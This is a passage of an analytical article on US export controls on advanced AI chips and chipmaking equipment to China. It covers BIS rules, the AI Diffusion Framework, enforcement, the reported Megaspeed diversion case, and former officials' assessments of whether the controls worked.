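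The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on restricted chips through cloud services. BIS asked cloud providers how it might regulate this, including whether they could check who their customers were. Elizabeth Rosenberg of CNAS told Export Compliance Daily that the revision showed a better understanding of legal workarounds but did not address cloud access.

A companion rule changed the equipment controls. Until then, a foreign-made machine was usually outside US jurisdiction if it contained only a small share of American parts. BIS removed that allowance for certain lithography machines, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. The rule also exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries from some of the limits on US persons, because the original rule had discouraged those companies from employing Americans.

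Raimondo promised to update the controls "at least annually". On December 2, 2023, she told a defence conference that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia had already designed three new chips for China in response to the October rule (Bloomberg, 2023). The company told Tom's Hardware that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" (*US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, 2023).

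Nvidia had a point, since BIS had published exact limits and the H20 complied with them. Raimondo never carried out her threat against the chip, which suggests either that she did not think it was dangerous enough or that changing a rule involving several departments took far longer than a day. Her position in the debate is also hard to place, because her department had reportedly argued in private for a looser limit, yet she publicly told chip executives that national security mattered more than short-term revenue.

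### The December 2024 rules

By 2024 Chinese chipmakers had found a way to work without EUV machines. Estevez told CSIS that they were using older lithography equipment to print one layer of a chip in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC had tried this in the 2010s, then waited for EUV before moving to smaller sizes. Multi-patterning is expensive and spoils many chips, but a factory with enough state support can afford it.

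Allen had heard from someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, and that only 20 percent of the chips from that production line worked. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) He said the main obstacle was a shortage of deposition and etching tools, which the United States controlled. His figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, the controls had kept production small without preventing it.

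BIS responded on December 2, 2024, with controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two objectives for the package: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of a domestic chip industry. Two years earlier, Estevez had insisted that BIS was not trying to damage China's economy. The bureau still justified its goals on military grounds, but it was now openly trying to hold back China's chip industry.

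The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. A Chinese company could design its own processor and have SMIC make it, but without this memory the processor would be idle much of the time. The restriction covered both American and foreign-made memory, but not memory already built into a finished processor, so it did not affect the H20.

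Two new foreign direct product rules extended US jurisdiction over equipment made abroad. The first applied when a seller knew that specified equipment was going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covered a wider range of equipment, but only when certain companies on the Entity List were involved. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counted sixteen such companies. Under related provisions, a single American chip inside a machine could bring the machine under US law.

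Allied governments had known that Washington might use these powers in 2022, but BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands. In January Estevez said he preferred to negotiate because it might be unwise to impose the rule on a country that hosted American forces and could become a target for an adversary's missiles. The exemptions left much of the policy dependent on how far the two countries would tighten their own rules, which was still less than Washington wanted.

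Raimondo led much of the pressure on allies. A person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that she was willing to use threats to get them to do more. That is consistent with the account of her position on the A800, because if American companies had to give up sales, a commerce secretary had good reason to make sure that Japanese and Dutch companies did not pick them up.

BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, mostly toolmakers but also chip factories and investment companies. Estevez said that about 120 were Chinese toolmakers, and that the aim was to deny them parts for the foreign machines they were trying to copy. In 2020 Khan and Flynn had argued that China would struggle to build its own equipment, and BIS was now trying to keep that difficult.

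In October 2024, news reports suggested that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. Allen told Estevez he had heard that TSMC, rather than SMIC, had made the great majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips. US rules already barred such production, but TSMC could obey them only if it knew who its real customer was. BIS then issued a rule requiring closer scrutiny by chip factories.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

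China already had a thriving black market in Nvidia chips, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* reported in December 2024, and officials worried about purchases through South-East Asia and the Gulf. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

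The framework divided countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips for use in those countries almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained subject to a presumption of denial. The third group included most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states. Each had a basic allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which it could double by signing an agreement with Washington.

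Small orders did not count towards the allowance. A buyer in the middle group could receive chips with a combined performance score of up to 26.9 million a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. Estevez gave the example of a bank building its own server farm, which he said "doesn't even require a license".

Large cloud companies could exceed the national allowances by getting their data centres approved in advance. They had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report to BIS on their chips. A company based in one of the allied countries also had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within that group, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

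The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can be copied to run the model elsewhere. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and developers could still publish weights openly. Restricting chips would achieve less if China could steal a finished model, and Estevez gave theft as one reason for the security terms. When a student asked how BIS could enforce the control, he replied that companies did not want their weights moving around the world either. That is probably true, but a company that wants to keep its weights secret may still fail to protect them from a foreign intelligence service.

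The push for the framework most likely came from the White House, with support from the Pentagon, though exactly who drove it is unclear. The Carnegie Endowment calls the NSC's technology directorate a central driver of the chip controls and describes limits on the spread of large data centres as part of the same strategy. A former official told its researchers that the idea resembled "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official, also worked on the rule, and BIS had to turn it into regulation.

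Horowitz told The Wire China that having more American technology abroad made it more likely that some would reach China, but that tighter restrictions might leave more room for Chinese suppliers. The framework was a bet that China could not yet fill that gap. Allen's information about SMIC supported that bet, at least in the short term, since a country that could not get Nvidia chips would have had few Chinese ones to buy instead.

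Nvidia criticized the rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass", drafted in secret and without proper review by Congress. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, had warned before publication that it would hand the AI market to China and divide the United States from its partners. His warning about partners was hard to answer, because the framework treated Poland, a NATO ally, as less trusted than Ireland.

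Asked why BIS was issuing so many rules in the Biden administration's last days, Estevez said that a new team could lose months learning how to issue a rule. He also pointed to the framework's 120-day comment period, which gave that team time to change it. Most of the framework's requirements would not apply until May 15, 2025, so the Trump administration had to decide whether to enforce them. It dropped the rule that month.

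### Axelrod's enforcement record

Each new rule gave Matthew Axelrod's office more to enforce. In February 2023 Commerce and the Justice Department set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop Russia, China and Iran from illegally acquiring advanced technology. It brought together prosecutors and agents from BIS, the FBI and other agencies, eventually in seventeen locations. In *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024), Axelrod said the strike force had publicly charged 25 criminal cases by December 2024, which he called a 50 percent increase on the previous two years.

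Many of the cases concerned Russia's war in Ukraine or parts for Iranian drones and missiles. The China cases included a guilty plea over exports of chipmaking equipment and charges over AI trade secrets from Google. The cases show that investigators were active, but they are poor evidence of how well BIS kept restricted AI chips out of China.

The office's best-known penalty enforced the Trump administration's 2020 rule on Huawei. In April 2023 Seagate, an American company, agreed to pay $300 million over allegations that it had shipped millions of hard disk drives to Huawei without a licence. It was the largest standalone administrative penalty in the agency's history. Allen complained to Estevez that recent fines seemed tiny compared with the sales involved, though Seagate's was more than a quarter of its sales to Huawei, which were about $1.1 billion. Estevez said BIS had started with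 a higher figure, and had to consider legal limits and whether a case was worth taking to court.

Axelrod relied heavily on companies to report themselves and one another. He made it an aggravating factor for a company to find a significant violation and choose not to disclose it, and he offered credit to companies that reported competitors. Axelrod said in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (2024) that BIS received nearly 80 percent more disclosures of potentially serious violations in the 2023 financial year than in the year before. This approach works best with companies that have a reputation and an American business to protect, and is much less effective against shell companies set up to smuggle chips.

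His office had little choice, because it had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, while in 2021 American companies had made more than 32 million exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Raimondo publicly asked for more money in December 2023, and a year later Axelrod was still quoting her comparison of the budget to "the cost of a few fighter jets".

Estevez told CSIS that his budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office dealing with risks such as Chinese software in cars. Over the same period, licensing work had at least doubled and individual rules had grown to about 250 pages. Many of the goods were no longer made in the United States, so agents could not stop them at an American port. He wanted more agents and licensing officers, and software that could trace supply chains.

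In October 2024, BIS began using a system, built with the National Security Agency, that checks the foreign parties in every licence application against intelligence records. Staff had previously done this by hand for about 800 of the roughly 40,000 applications each year. In its first two months, the system screened more than 7,300 applications and identified over 420 that needed a closer look. But when Estevez wanted to know which licences BIS had granted to a company on its Entity List, someone still had to search the records manually.

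## The officials' accounts since leaving office, and what became of the controls

After leaving government in January 2025, the officials continued to argue about the controls with the new administration and sometimes with one another. Sullivan became a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School and hosts a podcast with Jon Finer, his former deputy. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that Raimondo also joined in 2025. Buchanan returned to Johns Hopkins University, and Khan became a fellow at the Institute for Progress, which has argued against selling China advanced AI chips. Kendler joined Mayer Brown and Axelrod joined Gibson Dunn, both law firms that advise companies on export rules.

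Chhabra has the most obvious commercial interest, as head of national security at Anthropic, which lobbies for strict controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs many advanced chips, so it stands to gain if fewer go to China. Nvidia, which lobbies for looser controls, would gain a large market from them. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) also asked Congress to consider barring companies headquartered in China from all leading American models. Anthropic had already barred such companies from its own models, so a law would mainly restrict its American rivals.

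### What the second Trump administration changed

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule remained law, however, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 19, 2026.

The administration also changed its mind about the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its processing score is more than six times the H20's.

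BIS wrote the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with performance scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Kendler had told exporters in 2022 that BIS controlled technical specifications, not "AI". Numerical limits are easy for exporters to apply, but a new administration can also easily raise them. Trump's officials kept her method and added a limit on memory speed, which Biden's rules had lacked.

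Estevez told The Wire China that he would not have allowed the H200, which he called "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". Sullivan called the decision to allow it "a gift to China" in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. He argued that Alibaba and Tencent could now use American chips to build data centres abroad and sell Chinese models to the rest of the world.

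In 2022 Sullivan ran an exercise in the Situation Room on how an AI race with China might unfold. He later admitted to The Verge that none of the scenarios had the United States rolling back its own controls, and said this may have been "a failure of imagination". Estevez was less surprised. When he and his colleagues met at Stanford after leaving office to review their work on AI, they thought Trump relaxing the controls was one of the greatest risks, though they could no longer do anything about it.

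### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the press reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips on behalf of Chinese users. The October 2023 rule already covered Chinese-owned companies abroad. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) used *New York Times* reporting to explain how Megaspeed got around the rule.

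Three weeks after BIS tightened the rule, a holding company owned by Megaspeed's leader, Alice Huang, transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Even so, it won a large commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

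Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. The Biden administration, where McGuire worked on the controls, did not close that gap.

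News reports also alleged that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence and had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board pushed Jensen Huang out in November, then reinstated him after Trump intervened, according to *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (The Long Game Podcast, 2026). On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

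In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. He also said he had not believed Alice Huang was an intelligence agent and had never given her confidential information. His defence rests on what Nvidia believed, and leaves open what it should have noticed about a company with no customers and almost no money. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire called Jensen Huang's answers evasive.

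Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon interviewed Buchanan for NPR about what Huang's return meant for chip exports (*Ex-White House AI adviser weighs in on national security*, 2026). Sullivan told CNN that the affair looked more like large-scale evasion of the controls than a spy story, and that nobody had established Alice Huang's links to Chinese intelligence. According to Newtalk's *美前國安顧問：輝達看似規避晶片管制 難說有法律風險* (2026), he thought Nvidia had apparently broken the spirit of the rules and perhaps their wording. He found its legal risk hard to judge because its executives were in close contact with the Commerce Department and would say they had told it everything.

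In mid-November the administration issued a new rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

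The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unusually credited other departments with its own rule on remote access. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the Commerce Department as finishing the rule, but the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls it "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. The Treasury had been the strongest opponent of the chip controls in 2021, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, was now defending them. He said in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

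The new rule repeals the diffusion framework but revives part of its purpose. Estevez told The Wire China that he had never liked "some of the factors" in the framework, but he did not say which ones. He still defended its basic bargain of plentiful chips in return for security standards. If BIS had enforced the framework from May 2025, Megaspeed would probably have found it harder to buy chips after that, but it would still have made its purchases in 2023 and 2024.

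### Was smuggling marginal?

Estevez spoke to The Wire China several months before the Megaspeed reports. He accepted that Chinese buyers could get chips on the black market, and pointed out that prosecutors were indicting people for smuggling H200-type chips on the day Trump approved the sale of those chips. But he doubted that smuggling, which he described as "a little drip here, a little drip there," could supply the volume China needed.

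The Megaspeed figures point to much more than a trickle of chips. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. If each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of a server, that would buy 200,000 chips. Sullivan spoke on CNN of hundreds of thousands of chips. By comparison, the diffusion framework's basic allowance for a whole country was about 50,000 H100s.

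According to Newtalk, many of these chips went to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia that appear to have sold computing power to Chinese companies, and only some may have travelled on to China. Estevez had warned in the same interview that remote access was "a riskier issue" than smuggling, and he was right. He may also be right that few chips physically reached China by comparison. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia much as it can on smuggled ones in Shenzhen, so his claim that the wall was holding depends on the total number of both, for which nobody has published a reliable figure.

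The case also reflects badly on how BIS enforced its rules. Axelrod's small office had relied on companies to police themselves. McGuire sees Megaspeed as "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang, on the opposite side of the debate, told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Estevez said there were about 175 officers and agreed that this was too few to track chips made abroad, sold legally in a third country and then smuggled onward.

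### Did the controls slow China?

In December 2024, weeks after her department issued rules meant to impair China's chip industry, Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". Estevez told The Wire China she meant that the controls would work only until China spent enough to find ways around them, so the United States had to use the delay to move ahead. That is a sensible view of export controls, and evidently his own, but it is a generous reading of her words, because people don't usually call a useful delay a fool's errand. Her remark fits better with the doubts that other former officials attribute to her.

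The value of a delay depends on what the officials wanted to delay. Buchanan has said that nuclear weapons and codebreaking were reason enough for the policy, but Chhabra disagrees in part. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he recalled that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest reasons to explain in 2022, although much of the real concern was language models. He said that nuclear and weapons work uses these chips, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. A weapons laboratory can manage with a modest number of smuggled chips, while a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands, which are much harder to hide.

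Chhabra argues that the controls should be judged by where China would be without them. He told the Senate that China lacked only chips, since it has plenty of engineers and money and in 2024 added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States. In late 2025 he estimated that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designers' output was probably about a hundred times larger. These figures are rough and Chhabra is an interested party, but he cited testimony by Trump's commerce secretary and head of BIS for them.

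Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, made a similar argument on Sullivan's podcast in December 2026. He said that without export controls, China would be the world's second-largest maker of leading-edge chips, behind Taiwan and far ahead of South Korea and the United States. If Miller is right, the controls had a large effect, but through the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including the first Trump administration's block on EUV machines. His claim is not evidence that banning the sale of finished chips did much.

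The gap between AI models is much smaller. The Wire China suggested to Estevez that, by some measures, Chinese AI companies were about level with American ones. He replied that his team had never expected a huge gap and had only tried to keep it as large as possible. He said China still had to link together many weaker chips, which cost more and used more electricity.

The performance of Chinese AI models is a poor measure of how well the controls work, because a Chinese developer can narrow the gap with American models without better Chinese chips. It can train on the answers of an American model, a technique called distillation, or it can rent or smuggle American hardware. In April 2026 Huawei said DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to run on Huawei's chips, but according to some reports, DeepSeek may have trained it on restricted Nvidia chips.

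The controls most likely made AI development slower and more expensive in China, and had their clearest effect on chip manufacturing. They did not give American companies a lead of several years in models. Because Megaspeed could evade the controls on this scale, the results are also not evidence of what a well-enforced version would have done.

### Did they speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Huang argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, a view the Treasury shared in 2021. By this reasoning, the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

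The former officials reply that China was going to replace American chips anyway. Estevez pointed out that Beijing had announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and said China would buy American technology only until it could make its own. Sullivan gave The Verge the example of Tesla, which entered China hoping for a billion customers and helped create competitors that overtook it. Chhabra described the same pattern to ChinaTalk and said there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping it.

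The officials make a good case that China wanted self-sufficiency, but that doesn't mean it would have got there quickly. Chhabra himself dates the turning point to the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, after which he said depending on American technology was a bad bet for Beijing. If those restrictions changed China's calculations, the much broader ones of 2022 probably did too. Estevez went too far when he said that nothing his administration did would have changed China's course.

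It is also unclear whether continued sales would have kept Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out to Chhabra that Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips and Google trains them on its own chips, even though both companies had only commercial reasons to stop relying on Nvidia's software. Chhabra agreed and said that a state committed to making the same switch could probably do it.

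China was still far from self-sufficient in chips by the middle of the decade. It imported more than $400 billion of them in 2024, compared with the $260 billion a year that *Agile Alliances* had reported in 2020. Most were ordinary chips that the controls didn't cover, so the total is weak evidence about AI chips. In April 2025 Xi spoke of a shortage of "key core technologies". The chip ban probably increased demand for Chinese AI chips, as Khan and Flynn had feared in 2020, while the equipment controls limited their production.

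Sullivan often cites Nvidia's share price when discussing whether the controls damaged the company. He told CNN that Nvidia was worth about $340 billion when the controls began and $3.6 trillion at the time of the interview. That growth shows that the controls did not cripple Nvidia, but it might have earned more with China as a customer.

### Did the allies do enough?

Estevez says talks with Japan and the Netherlands brought the three countries' rules "close to parity", but left American companies at some disadvantage in places. Chhabra was more critical. He told the Senate that the administration's efforts with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan "did not go far enough or quickly enough" to stop China stockpiling equipment. He also complained that Chinese factories could still get parts and servicing from allied suppliers.

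The two men are partly answering different questions. Estevez was asking whether American companies had a level playing field, and Chhabra was asking whether China could still get what it needed. The record supports Chhabra on the second question, since the allied rules took effect months after the American ones and did not stop routine servicing. Chhabra ran the White House side of the policy, so he is also criticising his own work. Self-criticism is usually credible, but his also supports the stricter controls that his employer wants.

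They also differ about what to do next. Chhabra wants equipment restrictions to cover all of China, not just its advanced factories. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would ban the export of all ASML immersion lithography machines to China, and McGuire expects it to pass by the end of 2026. Estevez dislikes the bill because it would impose American rules on allied companies and so take away Washington's room to negotiate. Yet he also says some allied governments would have preferred Washington to impose its rules, so a law might do less diplomatic harm than he fears.

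### Did they provoke the rare-earth restrictions?

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. In 2025 it restricted their export under rules that also applied to goods made abroad, much as the American chip controls did. Estevez told The Wire China that Beijing was responding to Trump's tariffs. If Beijing had wanted to retaliate for the chip controls, he argued, it would have done so when they came out. But he granted that China "learned the playbook of chokepoints" from watching Washington.

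The timing of China's first restrictions supports Estevez's account, since China announced them in April 2025, two days after Trump's sweeping tariffs. The expansion that autumn fits his account less well, because it came right after the Trump administration announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. Estevez had considered a similar rule but decided against it because some affiliates were harmless and he preferred to choose targets one by one. The Affiliates Rule was an export control, so export controls did play a part in the dispute, even if his own did not.

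He is also wrong that China did not respond directly under Biden. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS issued its last big package of controls on chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, plainly in retaliation. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these minerals, though they are not rare earths.

Estevez says that before every major control, his team considered whether it would work, whether BIS could enforce it, whether it needed allies and what retaliation was likely. But Sullivan has conceded that the administration moved too slowly to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths.
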